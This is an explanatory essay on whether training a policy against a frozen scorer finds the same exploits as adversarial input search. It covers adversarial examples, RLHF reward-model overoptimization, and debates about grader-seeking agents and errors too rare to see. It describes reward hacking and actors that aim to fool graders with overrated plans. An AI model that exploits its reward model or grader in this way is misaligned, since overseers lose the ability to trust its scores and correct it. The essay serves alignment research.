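# Adversarial input search versus weight-space training as models of optimization strength

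## Two ways of searching for a high score

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which usually stay fixed afterwards, so the network applies the same calculation to every input. The output is often a score. For example, an image classifier estimates the probability that a photograph shows a panda, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answer by how much a human reader would like it. A scorer is any model whose output a search tries to maximize. Classifiers, reward models, critics (networks that estimate how well a course of action will turn out) and judges (language models that grade text) can all be scorers.

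There are two common ways to get a high score from a scorer with fixed weights. Input search alters a single input, such as a picture, until its score rises. Weight-space training changes the weights of a second network, the policy, so that the inputs it produces for the scorer get higher scores on average. Either search can end in an exploit, which is an input that the scorer rates highly but that is bad by the standard the scorer was meant to capture.

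### What the gradient adjusts

Write the scorer as s(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the weights. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that the searcher is free to adjust, and each slope gives the change in the output per small change in that number. Which numbers count as adjustable is up to the searcher. To train the scorer in the first place, engineers hold the examples fixed and compute slopes for the weights. To search for an input, they freeze the weights and compute slopes for the pixels. The machinery (backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers) is the same, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out in their survey of the technique. Each step of the input search is

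x_new = x + ε · ∂s/∂x

with ε a small step size. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the gradient has 150,528 slopes, and the search can use all of them at once.

Training a policy also keeps the scorer's weights frozen, but it adjusts a further set of numbers, the policy's own weights. Unlike a change to a picture, which affects only that picture, a change to these weights alters the policy's behavior on every prompt.

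### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported how badly classifiers fare under input search, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x that a classifier labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would make it give x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving that exactly is hard, so they used a standard numerical optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's loss on the chosen label. This succeeded on every picture they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every photograph in a random selection "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which a viewer can hardly see.

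Random noise does far less damage than tailored changes. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, tailored changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues named their altered pictures adversarial examples, and the term has kept its meaning. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines one as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that causes a wrong output.

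A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimizer with a single step. Let J be the classifier's loss, which is high when its answer is wrong. Their fast gradient sign method finds the slope of J for each pixel and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

With ε at 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, the step made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

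Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as many small changes adding up. Suppose a scorer computes the log-odds of a label by multiplying each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Moving every pixel by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5, which multiplies the odds by about 36,000. If the steps have random signs instead, most of them cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.03.

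Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far this account applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it. Networks of the common type consist of many linear pieces joined together, and on Goodfellow's account a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the networks were less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The sign method works, but its inventors' explanation of why it works is at best incomplete.

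Researchers have also disagreed about where adversarial examples lie. Szegedy and colleagues placed them in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues placed them in broad regions that any large enough step roughly in line with the gradient would reach. A search less precise than following the gradient is much more likely to succeed if Goodfellow and colleagues are right.

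The standard stronger attack is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted as their test of a classifier. It takes many small sign steps. If a step takes the picture outside a small "ball" around the original, the attack moves it back to the nearest point inside. In their main experiments, the ball was the set of pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. They ran the attack on a classifier of small color photographs (the CIFAR10 dataset) that they had trained to resist such attacks. Accuracy was 87.3% on untouched pictures, 56.1% after the one-step method, 50.0% after 7 steps of the stronger attack and 45.8% after 20. The ball was the same size throughout, so the extra failures came from searching harder inside it. The returns level off, however. From 100,000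 random starting points around a picture, the attack ended at similar values of the loss, which led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### Ascent without a limit

The ball keeps the altered picture close to a real one. Without it, the search can move to any picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with slight noise added. They followed the gradient to raise one class's probability until it reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting pictures were unrecognizable. The same three researchers show the plainest case in their 2019 survey, where the search turns random static into different static that the classifier labels "bell pepper". Researchers who wanted to see what individual neurons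 respond to had the same problem. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that simple ascent gives an image full of noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns, even with a carefully tuned step size.

Some scorers give high scores to random inputs, so no search is needed. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a digit classifier. On 98.35% of them it gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. They could train a network to make no such errors on noise, but changing the noise by one gradient step still fooled it. They concluded that models built from linear parts behave sensibly only on a very thin manifold around the training data. A manifold is, loosely, a curved surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs, and an input is off-manifold when it is unlike anything in the training data.

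Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's leading hypothesis for why a classifier is so confident far from its training data was that it only has to draw boundaries between its classes. The region on the panda side of the boundary can be vastly larger than the part that pandas occupy, and a point deep inside that region gets a high score however little it resembles a panda. On this view, small-ball attacks and unlimited ones exploit somewhat different weaknesses, because a small-ball attack needs a precise direction, while an unlimited one mostly needs the freedom to move far from the data.

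### Training a policy against a reward model

A policy maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the actions are the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) of its reply. Policies are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used the sign method to make invisible changes to the screen images that game-playing policies received, which in many cases cut the policies' performance by half or more. That experiment targeted the policy, but when engineers train a policy against a scorer, the training is a search that targets the scorer.

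The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but it is the part that depends most on a learned model of what people like.

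An early and well-documented case is the summarizer of Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Labelers read a Reddit post and a pair of summaries and picked the better one. The reward model began as a language model, to which the researchers added a final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for post x and summary y. They trained it to minimize, over all the pairs,

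loss = −log σ( r(x, better summary) − r(x, worse summary) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a probability. Behind the formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the account of *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it assumes that the probability of a person preferring one option to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%.

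This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the score has no natural zero or ceiling. The loss also constrains the score directly only on the kinds of text that labelers compared. On other text the reward model extrapolates, much as the digit classifier did on static. Even on familiar text the labels are somewhat noisy. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

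Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries likelier. The quantity to maximize, averaged over posts and over the policy's own summaries, is

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to summary y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. If training has made a summary 1,000 times more likely, the logarithm is 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.69 points of reward. In token-by-token implementations, the penalty applies to each token and the reward usually arrives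 at the end, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring, when it might otherwise collapse into a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries close to those that the reward model saw in training. The ball in projected gradient descent serves roughly the second purpose, but it measures distance differently, by limiting how far each pixel may move. The KL penalty is large when the policy adopts text that the starting model would almost never have written, even if only a few odd tokens separate it from ordinary text, and small when the policy adopts text that the starting model was likely to write, even if that text is false or useless.

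### Proxy reward and gold reward

Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and the gold reward is the better standard used to check it, ideally careful human judgment. Human judgment is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) as the gold reward instead. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models while tracking both scores. This makes the gap between proxy and gold cheap to measure at every stage, but it doesn't detect exploits that both models score too highly.

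Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way. The crudest result is nonsensical text, the equivalent of the static that a classifier labels a bell pepper. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that a language model trained on a flawed reward model may produce such text by exploiting the flaws.

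A high-scoring picture of static is clearly an exploit, but milder cases are harder to judge. In an earlier summarization project that Stiennon and colleagues built on, labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the trained policy learned to copy heavily. The labelers rated its summaries highly, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues' own policies learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over ordinary supervised training. Whether that third was an exploit depends on the standard, since a longer summary may cover more of the post.

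The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a function that judges almost every natural input correctly is still unsafe if it drives an enormous search for unnatural inputs, on which it may behave very differently. Gradient search in input space is one such search, and it readily finds exploits, sometimes in one step. Training a policy is also a search for high scores, but it adjusts weights instead of inputs and works under different constraints, so whether it finds exploits too is a separate question.

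## The claim to be tested: will training find what input search finds?

Much of the argument over this question has been about pictures of faces. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, listed holes she saw in the usual case that advanced AI threatens human survival. One target was Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, so that if a single component such as boredom were left out, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Almost none of the computer-generated faces on the website This Person Does Not Exist looked blatantly wrong to her, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A person writing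 down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose, but learning from data produces other errors, which Grace expected to be small.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, was unmoved. He asked to be woken when the "maximally-facelike image" looks human.

The website's faces came from a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and another, the discriminator, estimates whether a picture is a real photograph. Engineers train the two in alternation, so the discriminator keeps learning to detect the generator's latest fakes. Grace was describing the pictures the generator produces, while Soares was asking for the picture that a scorer, such as the discriminator, rates highest.

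One commenter thought Soares's request was confused. To a machine learning researcher, the commenter argued, the "most face-like" picture would be the one at the generator's point of highest probability density. In StyleGAN2-ADA, setting all the random numbers to zero produces that picture, and it is an ordinary face. Another commenter answered that the most probable output doesn't help a system that is trying to achieve something. The most probable essay, for example, is a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length. Someone who wants a very good essay needs a scorer that still works on essays selected for their high scores.

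A third participant objected that image generators sample from a learned distribution of realistic pictures rather than maximizing a score, and that extra computing power makes the samples more realistic, not more extreme. The participant added that a discriminator alone could never produce a good picture, because it has learned only the boundaries between categories. This agrees with Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's explanation of why unlimited gradient ascent produces static.

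Each side was right about the object it considered. Someone judging a training run needs to know which of the two a policy comes to resemble when engineers train it against a fixed scorer.

### Two predictions about image generators

One commenter proposed a test in which the discriminator stops training while the generator keeps training against it, and predicted that the generator would start to produce strange, inhuman pictures. The commenter had not tried this, but saw the same arrangement in reinforcement learning, where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. If human labels stop arriving, the critic stops improving, and the actor can learn actions that the critic wrongly scores highly.

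A little algebra supports part of this prediction. Let G(z; φ) be the picture that a generator with weights φ makes from random numbers z, and let s be the frozen discriminator's score. Training now maximizes the average of s(G(z; φ)) over z. For any weights,

average over z of s(G(z; φ)) ≤ max over x of s(x)

and the two sides are equal only if the generator produces a top-scoring picture practically every time. An unlimited input search has the same ideal end point. Nothing in the training objective refers to real faces any longer. So if the generator goes on producing good faces, the reason must lie in its starting weights, in what its architecture can draw, or in how far training gets. Grace's example doesn't settle the matter, because her faces came from a process that kept correcting the discriminator.

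The other prediction concerns diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Engineers can steer the process toward a chosen class by adding a classifier's gradient at each step, a technique called guidance. One of Soares's defenders predicted that if engineers trained a diffusion model on every kind of picture except faces and then steered it with a face classifier, good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. On this view, guidance trades quality for typicality. Faces lose little quality only because they are typical of the usual training data, and plans unlike anything tried before would lose much more.

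Neither prediction came with an experiment. The closest thing to one was a remark, made without figures by the other side of the argument, that giving the scorer more influence over a diffusion model that generates plans makes the plans score higher but become less realistic. The missing-class test would also need careful interpretation, because bad faces might show only that the model never learned to draw faces. To count as exploits, the pictures would have to get a high score from the classifier while looking wrong to a person.

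The objective used in RLHF mixes the same two ingredients, a learned distribution and a score. The policy that maximizes it, KL penalty included, gives reply y a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

with π₀ again the starting model. As the penalty's weight β shrinks toward zero, this policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, which is Soares's object. As β grows, it returns to the starting model, which is Grace's. In between, the outcome depends on the numbers. With β at 0.1, an exploit that the starting model is a million times less likely to write than a good reply needs a lead of only 1.4 points of reward to become equally likely. Whether a real training run gets anywhere near this ideal policy is a further question.

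### Errors too rare to see

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, discussed Grace's essay with Ronny Fernandez soon after it appeared. Fernandez thought the passages on values were its strongest part, while Erdil thought the passage on fragility was its weakest. Erdil said nobody had expected a trained system to look wrong on the kind of case it was trained on. He thought the relevant question was whether anyone would have an arbitrarily powerful optimizer target the face model's representation of a face.

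Erdil guessed that of a million faces from the website, one or two would look very unrealistic. A bad picture does almost no harm, and engineers can correct the model afterwards. Good average performance is much less reassuring when a single mistake could be catastrophic, a distinction Erdil credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Fernandez added that people can judge pictures of faces almost flawlessly but not actions in the world, which may look successful when they aren't. Erdil agreed that this was an important difference.

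Looking at samples reveals little about what a search will find, because a search can find errors too rare to be likely to appear in the samples. Suppose one output in a million is an exploit with an exceptionally high score. A person who inspects 1,000 outputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. A search that draws ten million outputs and keeps the top scorer will almost certainly return one.

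A critic objected that nobody generates faces by maximizing a discriminator's score. Erdil replied that this was his point, and that people avoid the method because they know it fails. He also argued that a system restricted to sampling actions a human might take would be limited to plans that humans would think of. The critic answered that a planning model can learn from simulated futures as well as from human examples, and that engineers can keep retraining the scorer as the planner improves. The critic expected a different kind of failure, in which a strong generator paired with a weak scorer would produce a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse when asked for a happy person.

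"Finding exploits" might mean two things. A policy could find high-scoring outputs that look like static, or it could avoid those and still settle on fluent, plausible outputs that the scorer overrates. A strong prior protects against the first failure but much less against the second.

People's positions here don't follow from how worried they are about AI. Erdil told Fernandez that he was less worried than Grace. He later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay against Yudkowsky and Soares. In it, the three complain that their critics offer no standard argument to respond to. The face dispute, at least, can be stated in a form that experiments could refute.

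### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by Beren Millidge, gives the most developed version of the idea that trained networks don't compute a maximum. A direct optimizer works on each new case separately. Examples are a chess program that searches through possible moves and gradient ascent on an image. An amortized optimizer has learned a function from cases to answers, and it applies that function once to each new case. The computation needed to find good answers happens during training and is spread over later uses.

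Millidge wrote the distinction in the language of statistical inference, where the task is to find parameters θ that explain a data point x:

θ*_direct = argmin over θ of KL[ q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ) ]

θ*_amortized = argmin over φ of E[ L(θ*, f(x; φ)) ]

In the first line, a separate search for each x makes the distribution q match p as closely as possible. In the second, training sets the weights φ so that the function f reproduces known solutions θ* with the least average loss L.

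A commenter found faults in both lines. The first compares a distribution over θ with a joint distribution over x and θ, which are different kinds of object. Millidge had also labelled the result of the second line θ, although the search is over φ. And the choice of statistical inference seemed odd for a distinction that Millidge had introduced with planning. The commenter's replacement is simpler. If g(x) is the system's answer to case x, then

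direct: g(x) = argmin over y in A of L(y)

amortized: g(x) = f(x; φ̂), where φ̂ = argmin over φ of the average of L(y, f(x; φ)) over pairs (x, y) in a dataset D

Here A is the set of answers that the search can reach, which grows with computing power.

Millidge drew safety conclusions from this. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its network generalizes, and its behavior should stay concentrated around what the data contained. In the limit of infinite computation, the direct optimizer finds the best-scoring answer, while the amortized one finds the correct probability distribution over answers given its data. If the data make bad answers unlikely, more computation should make the amortized optimizer safer.

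That conclusion leans heavily on D. The formula assumes that someone has already collected a set of good answers, and in reinforcement learning nobody has. Millidge acknowledged the difficulty, noting that such methods must rely on proxies or on mathematical tricks that estimate a gradient without ever computing the solution. For a policy trained against a scorer s, the amortized line becomes

φ̂ = argmax over φ of the average of s(x, y), with y drawn from the policy f(x; φ)

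The policy generates its own examples, and the scorer determines which of them get reinforced. Another commenter noted that in reinforcement learning, extra computing power therefore mostly goes toward gathering more experience rather than fitting a fixed dataset more closely. If the policy happens to sample a bad answer that scores well, that answer enters the data and the policy learns it. An amortized policy may therefore be safe from exploits it never samples, but it has no special protection against those it does sample.

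A third commenter offered a cleaner comparison within language models. Best-of-N optimizes directly, by drawing many replies and keeping the one that scores highest. RLHF without its KL penalty moves that computation into training. Both use the same reward model, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the two methods' overoptimization curves have different shapes.

Many systems combine both kinds. In the Go program AlphaGo, a trained network proposes moves and a direct search chooses among them. Millidge also described step-by-step reasoning by language models as a basic form of planning. So a policy produced by weight-space training may still search when it runs.

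### Agents that seek high grades

Alex Turner drew a related distinction in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker. The essays describe a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's sole aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will yield, the actor aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the grader serves its aim as well as one that works.

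Turner and Baker based this on the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the best-looking of n options is also selecting for errors in their own judgment, and the effect grows with n. In the simplest case, all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans is then overrated by about 1.5 on average, the best of 1,000 by 3.2 and the best of a million by 4.9. Real graders can do worse, because some inputs may produce errors far larger than would be likely under a normal distribution. Turner thought there was about a 95% chance that engineers would fail to train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence. He expected adversarial inputs to cause little trouble when the actor chooses from a small set of actions, but serious trouble when an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English.

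Turner excluded ordinary training from this argument, so it supports Soares less than it might seem to. When engineers reward a policy for touching a diamond, the reward reshapes the network, but the resulting network need not seek reward. Turner imagined one child who cares about working hard and another who cares about plans that his mother would evaluate as hard work. Only the second child searches for her mistakes, looking for ways to fool his model of her as he grows cleverer.

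The distinction matters for how a trained agent acts, but it offers less reassurance about training itself. A policy can acquire an exploit without looking for one. If it happens to write a phrase that the reward model overrates, the update makes that phrase more likely, whatever goals the policy may have. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, treats a direct training signal as a risk factor. It predicts that a main AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the main system is optimized for the helper's output. The risk is lower when the helper only inspects the main system and training pursues a largely independent goal. The paper also lists the main system's ability, including its computing resources, as a risk factor.

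### Whether better training removes the flaws

The choice of search method would hardly matter if scorers had no exploits. In a 2018 exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes at length, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether scorers could be free of them. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns, meaning special inputs that look typical of the training data but break the intended labeling. He thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them, and that a sufficiently powerful intelligence would find them.

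Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity, and hence more data, to classify every small alteration of a picture correctly than to classify most pictures correctly. With enough of both, he thought, training on adversarial examples would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, which the essay describes, shows that a network can classify almost perfectly and still have flaws. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so it cut through one sphere or the other. The spheres therefore contained misclassified points, although random sampling had not hit any. This is a small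 example of Erdil's worry, but it doesn't decide between Yudkowsky and Christiano, since more data might correct the axes.

Ilyas and colleagues instead argued that adversarial examples arise because networks use patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. They trained a network only on altered pictures with the "wrong" labels the alterations had induced, and it performed well on ordinary pictures. If so, many squiggles are real regularities rather than random defects, which makes it easier to believe that better training could steer networks away from them. The essay leans cautiously toward Christiano's view, mainly because attacks on some specially trained classifiers also change what people see.

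A commenter on the essay doubted that this success would carry over to a scorer of plans. Adversarial training needs correct labels and a list of the alterations an attacker may make. Engineers can assume that a small change to a photograph leaves its label the same, but somebody has to judge whether an arbitrary plan is good, and human judgment may have squiggles of its own.

A practical alternative in RLHF is to let the policy find exploits, show them to human labelers, and retrain the reward model on their answers. Robustness then depends partly on how many labels each repair takes, provided that the labelers recognize the exploits. The case for expecting exploits is strongest for a frozen scorer, because it gets no such repairs.

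### What each side expects to observe

The positions predict different results in at least five kinds of experiment.

- Freeze a discriminator and keep training its generator. If training finds what input search finds, the score keeps rising while the pictures turn strange. If the learned distribution holds, they remain recognizable faces, perhaps with less variety.
- Steer an image model toward a class missing from its training data. Soares's defenders expect high-scoring pictures that look wrong. Their critics expect the problem to shrink as engineers scale up the generator and the scorer together.
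- Train a language policy for a long time against a fixed reward model. One side expects it to arrive eventually at the nonsense that input search finds. The other expects fluent text, whose faults are ones that the policy already produced now and then.
- Enlarge the set of possible actions while keeping the scorer the same. Turner's argument implies few exploits with a handful of actions and many with free text, at least for agents that search for high grades.
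- Give the scorer more capacity, more data and adversarial training. Christiano's view implies that exploits become rare even under strong input search. Yudkowsky's implies that weak searches begin to fail while a strong enough one still succeeds.

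## Separating the differences between the two searches

None of these experiments can isolate the effect of adjusting weights, because the searches that people usually compare differ in several other ways. Take the attack that made a classifier see a gibbon in a panda, and the training of Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer. They differ in five respects:

- What the search varies. The attack adjusted the pixels of one picture, and the training adjusted a network's weights.
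- What feedback it gets. The attack used the classifier's gradient, while PPO received only a score for each finished summary.
- How many inputs one solution must serve. The attack had to succeed on one panda, but a single set of weights had to summarize every Reddit post.
- What prior it starts from. Nothing in the attack favored natural-looking changes over unnatural ones. The summarizer began as a language model that already wrote fluent English, and the KL penalty kept it close to that model.
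- What the objective asks for. The attack aimed at a wrong answer, so any success was an exploit. The training aimed at a high score, which a good summary can also earn.

If the summarizer finds fewer exploits than the attack, any of the five differences could be the reason. Other methods combine these differences in other ways. Query attacks alter a single picture but use only the classifier's scores, while universal perturbations use the gradient but must fool the classifier on most pictures. Priors matter even among attacks on pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the geometric patterns in Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's fooling images to priors built into the search, because plain noise plus a gradient step also fooled classifiers.

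### Three update rules

As before, x is what the scorer grades, s(x) is its score, and ε is the step size. A policy or generator with weights φ receives z, which may be a prompt or a list of random numbers. The arrow means "replace with".

Ascent on the input is the rule from the start, with ∇ₓs(x) standing for the score's slopes:

x ← x + ε · ∇ₓs(x)

If a generator G(z; φ) produces x, engineers can pass those slopes back into its weights:

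φ ← φ + ε · average over z of J(z)ᵀ ∇ₓs(x), with x = G(z; φ)

J(z) is a table with a row for each output number and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the row's output number changes with the column's weight. By the chain rule, the product J(z)ᵀ∇ₓs(x) is the score's slope for each weight. Suppose raising one weight by a unit brightens one pixel by 2 and darkens another by 1, and the score's slopes for these pixels are 0.3 and 0.1. The slope for the weight is then 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

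*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) derives this update and notes that ordinary gradient search is a special case of it. If a generator ignores z and outputs its own weights, J is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the second rule becomes the first. Input search is therefore weight-space training of a trivial network with a single case to solve. The tutorial hypothesizes that training through the gradient works best where gradient search would also solve each case from scratch. It allows for exceptions, because a trained network can use information from other cases where a separate search would get stuck.

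The third rule, the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, needs no slopes from the scorer. The policy gives output x a probability π(x|z; φ), the engineers draw N outputs, and

φ ← φ + ε · (1/N) · Σₙ ( s(xₙ) − b ) · ∇φ log π(xₙ|zₙ; φ)

The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes output xₙ more likely. The rule moves the weights in that direction if xₙ scored above the baseline b, and in the opposite direction if it scored below.

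For a given z, the average score is the sum over x of π(x)·s(x). The scorer is frozen, so only π depends on φ, and the slope of the average is the sum of s(x)·∇π(x). Since ∇π = π·∇log π, that sum equals the average of s(x)·∇log π(x) over the policy's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling. Subtracting a constant b from s(x) doesn't change this average, because ∇log π averages to zero. PPO is a refinement of this rule.

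*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) compares the two ways of training weights. The score-function estimator works with any scorer that engineers can evaluate, and with discrete outputs such as words, but it is noisy. If the score is a sum of D terms, the estimate's variance can grow as D². The chain-rule estimator needs a differentiable scorer, and its variance has a bound that depends on how steep the scorer is but not on the number of dimensions. For sharply varying functions, the chain-rule estimate can be the noisier of the two.

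### A linear flaw with 10,000 coordinates

Suppose a scorer's output is an accurate rating of an input x plus an error w·x, where x has 10,000 coordinates and each weight in w is 0.01 or −0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum to explain adversarial examples. A search may change each coordinate by up to 0.01, which is too little to affect the real quality of x, so any gain in score comes from exploiting the error.

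In input search, the gradient gives w immediately. Moving each coordinate in the direction of its weight's sign gains 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 such moves gain 1.

Random signs mostly cancel, as before, leaving a standard deviation of 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, so the best of a million random tries gains about 0.05. The hundredfold gap between an aligned move and a typical random one is an instance of a general result. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a random direction must typically go about √d times as far as the best direction to change a classifier's answer, where d is the number of dimensions, if the boundary between classes curves little.

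For weight training, consider a network that adds the same offset v to every input, so that G(z; v) = z + v. J is again the identity, the slope for v is w for every input, and training ends with v = 0.01 · sign(w). The gain is 1 on every input, including those not in the training data. A real linear classifier behaves much like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging change for this classifier is the same pattern on every image, added for one digit and subtracted for the other. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in this way raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

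Without the gradient, an input search can still recover w exactly from 10,001 noiseless scores, one at the starting point and one for each of the 10,000 coordinates, tested one at a time. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) gives the same count, d + 1 queries, as necessary and sufficient to copy a linear model with a constant term.

REINFORCE can also find the right signs. Suppose the policy chooses each coordinate's sign by flipping a coin, with one weight setting each coin's bias, and all the coins start fair. REINFORCE adds up the sampled sign patterns, each multiplied by its score minus the baseline b, then takes one large step that biases each coin toward the sign of its coordinate in the sum. With 100 samples, about 54% of the signs are right and the gain is about 0.08, which beats the best of a million random tries. With 10,000 samples, 84% are right and the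 gain is 0.68, and with 100,000 the gain is almost 1. If the starting point scores 1 and b stays at zero, the same accuracy takes roughly 10,000 times as many samples.

For this scorer, the speed of the search depends on the feedback it gets, not on whether it changes weights or inputs. With the gradient, both searches raise the score by 1 almost immediately, while with scores alone both need thousands of evaluations. A rough gradient is often enough on real classifiers as well. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave an attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's coordinates and random signs for the rest. A single step still fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of the images.

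The equivalence assumes that the weights can produce the offset. If a network can shift its outputs in only 100 random directions out of the 10,000, its best shift of the same total length as the aligned one gains about 0.1 instead of 1. This follows from Fawzi and colleagues' more general result, in which the factor √d becomes √(d/m) for a search confined to m random directions.

### What breaks the example

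Real scoring functions are curved, so the gradient changes as a search moves. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that the slopes met on the way from a picture to its adversarial version differed from those at the picture by more than 250% on average. A search with access to the gradient can recompute it after each step, but a search with only scores has to estimate it again. For smooth bowl-shaped functions and exact scores, *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of queries needed to find the best point grows in proportion to the number of variables, d, at low accuracy, and rises toward d² as the required accuracy increases. The difference is large, since a quadratic in 10,000 variables has about 50 million coefficients. The theorem is about getting close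 to the optimum, but an exploit may need to go only part of the way.

Curvature can also favor training. REINFORCE raises the score averaged over the policy's samples, so a peak much narrower than the spread of those samples contributes little. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* describes the same effect when an objective is averaged over random perturbations, which removes poor local optima but may move the best point. A policy could therefore miss a narrow exploit that input search finds, but it could also get past a minor peak where input search stops.

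Flaws may vary by prompt. If each of 100 prompts had its own unrelated w, input search would still gain 1 on each, while the best single offset would gain only about 0.08 on average. A policy that reads the prompt can do better by learning which offset suits each prompt, but that is harder to learn and helps on new prompts only if the flaws follow a pattern. The single offset gains less because all the prompts share it, and sharing would limit input search equally if it had to find one change for all 100 prompts.

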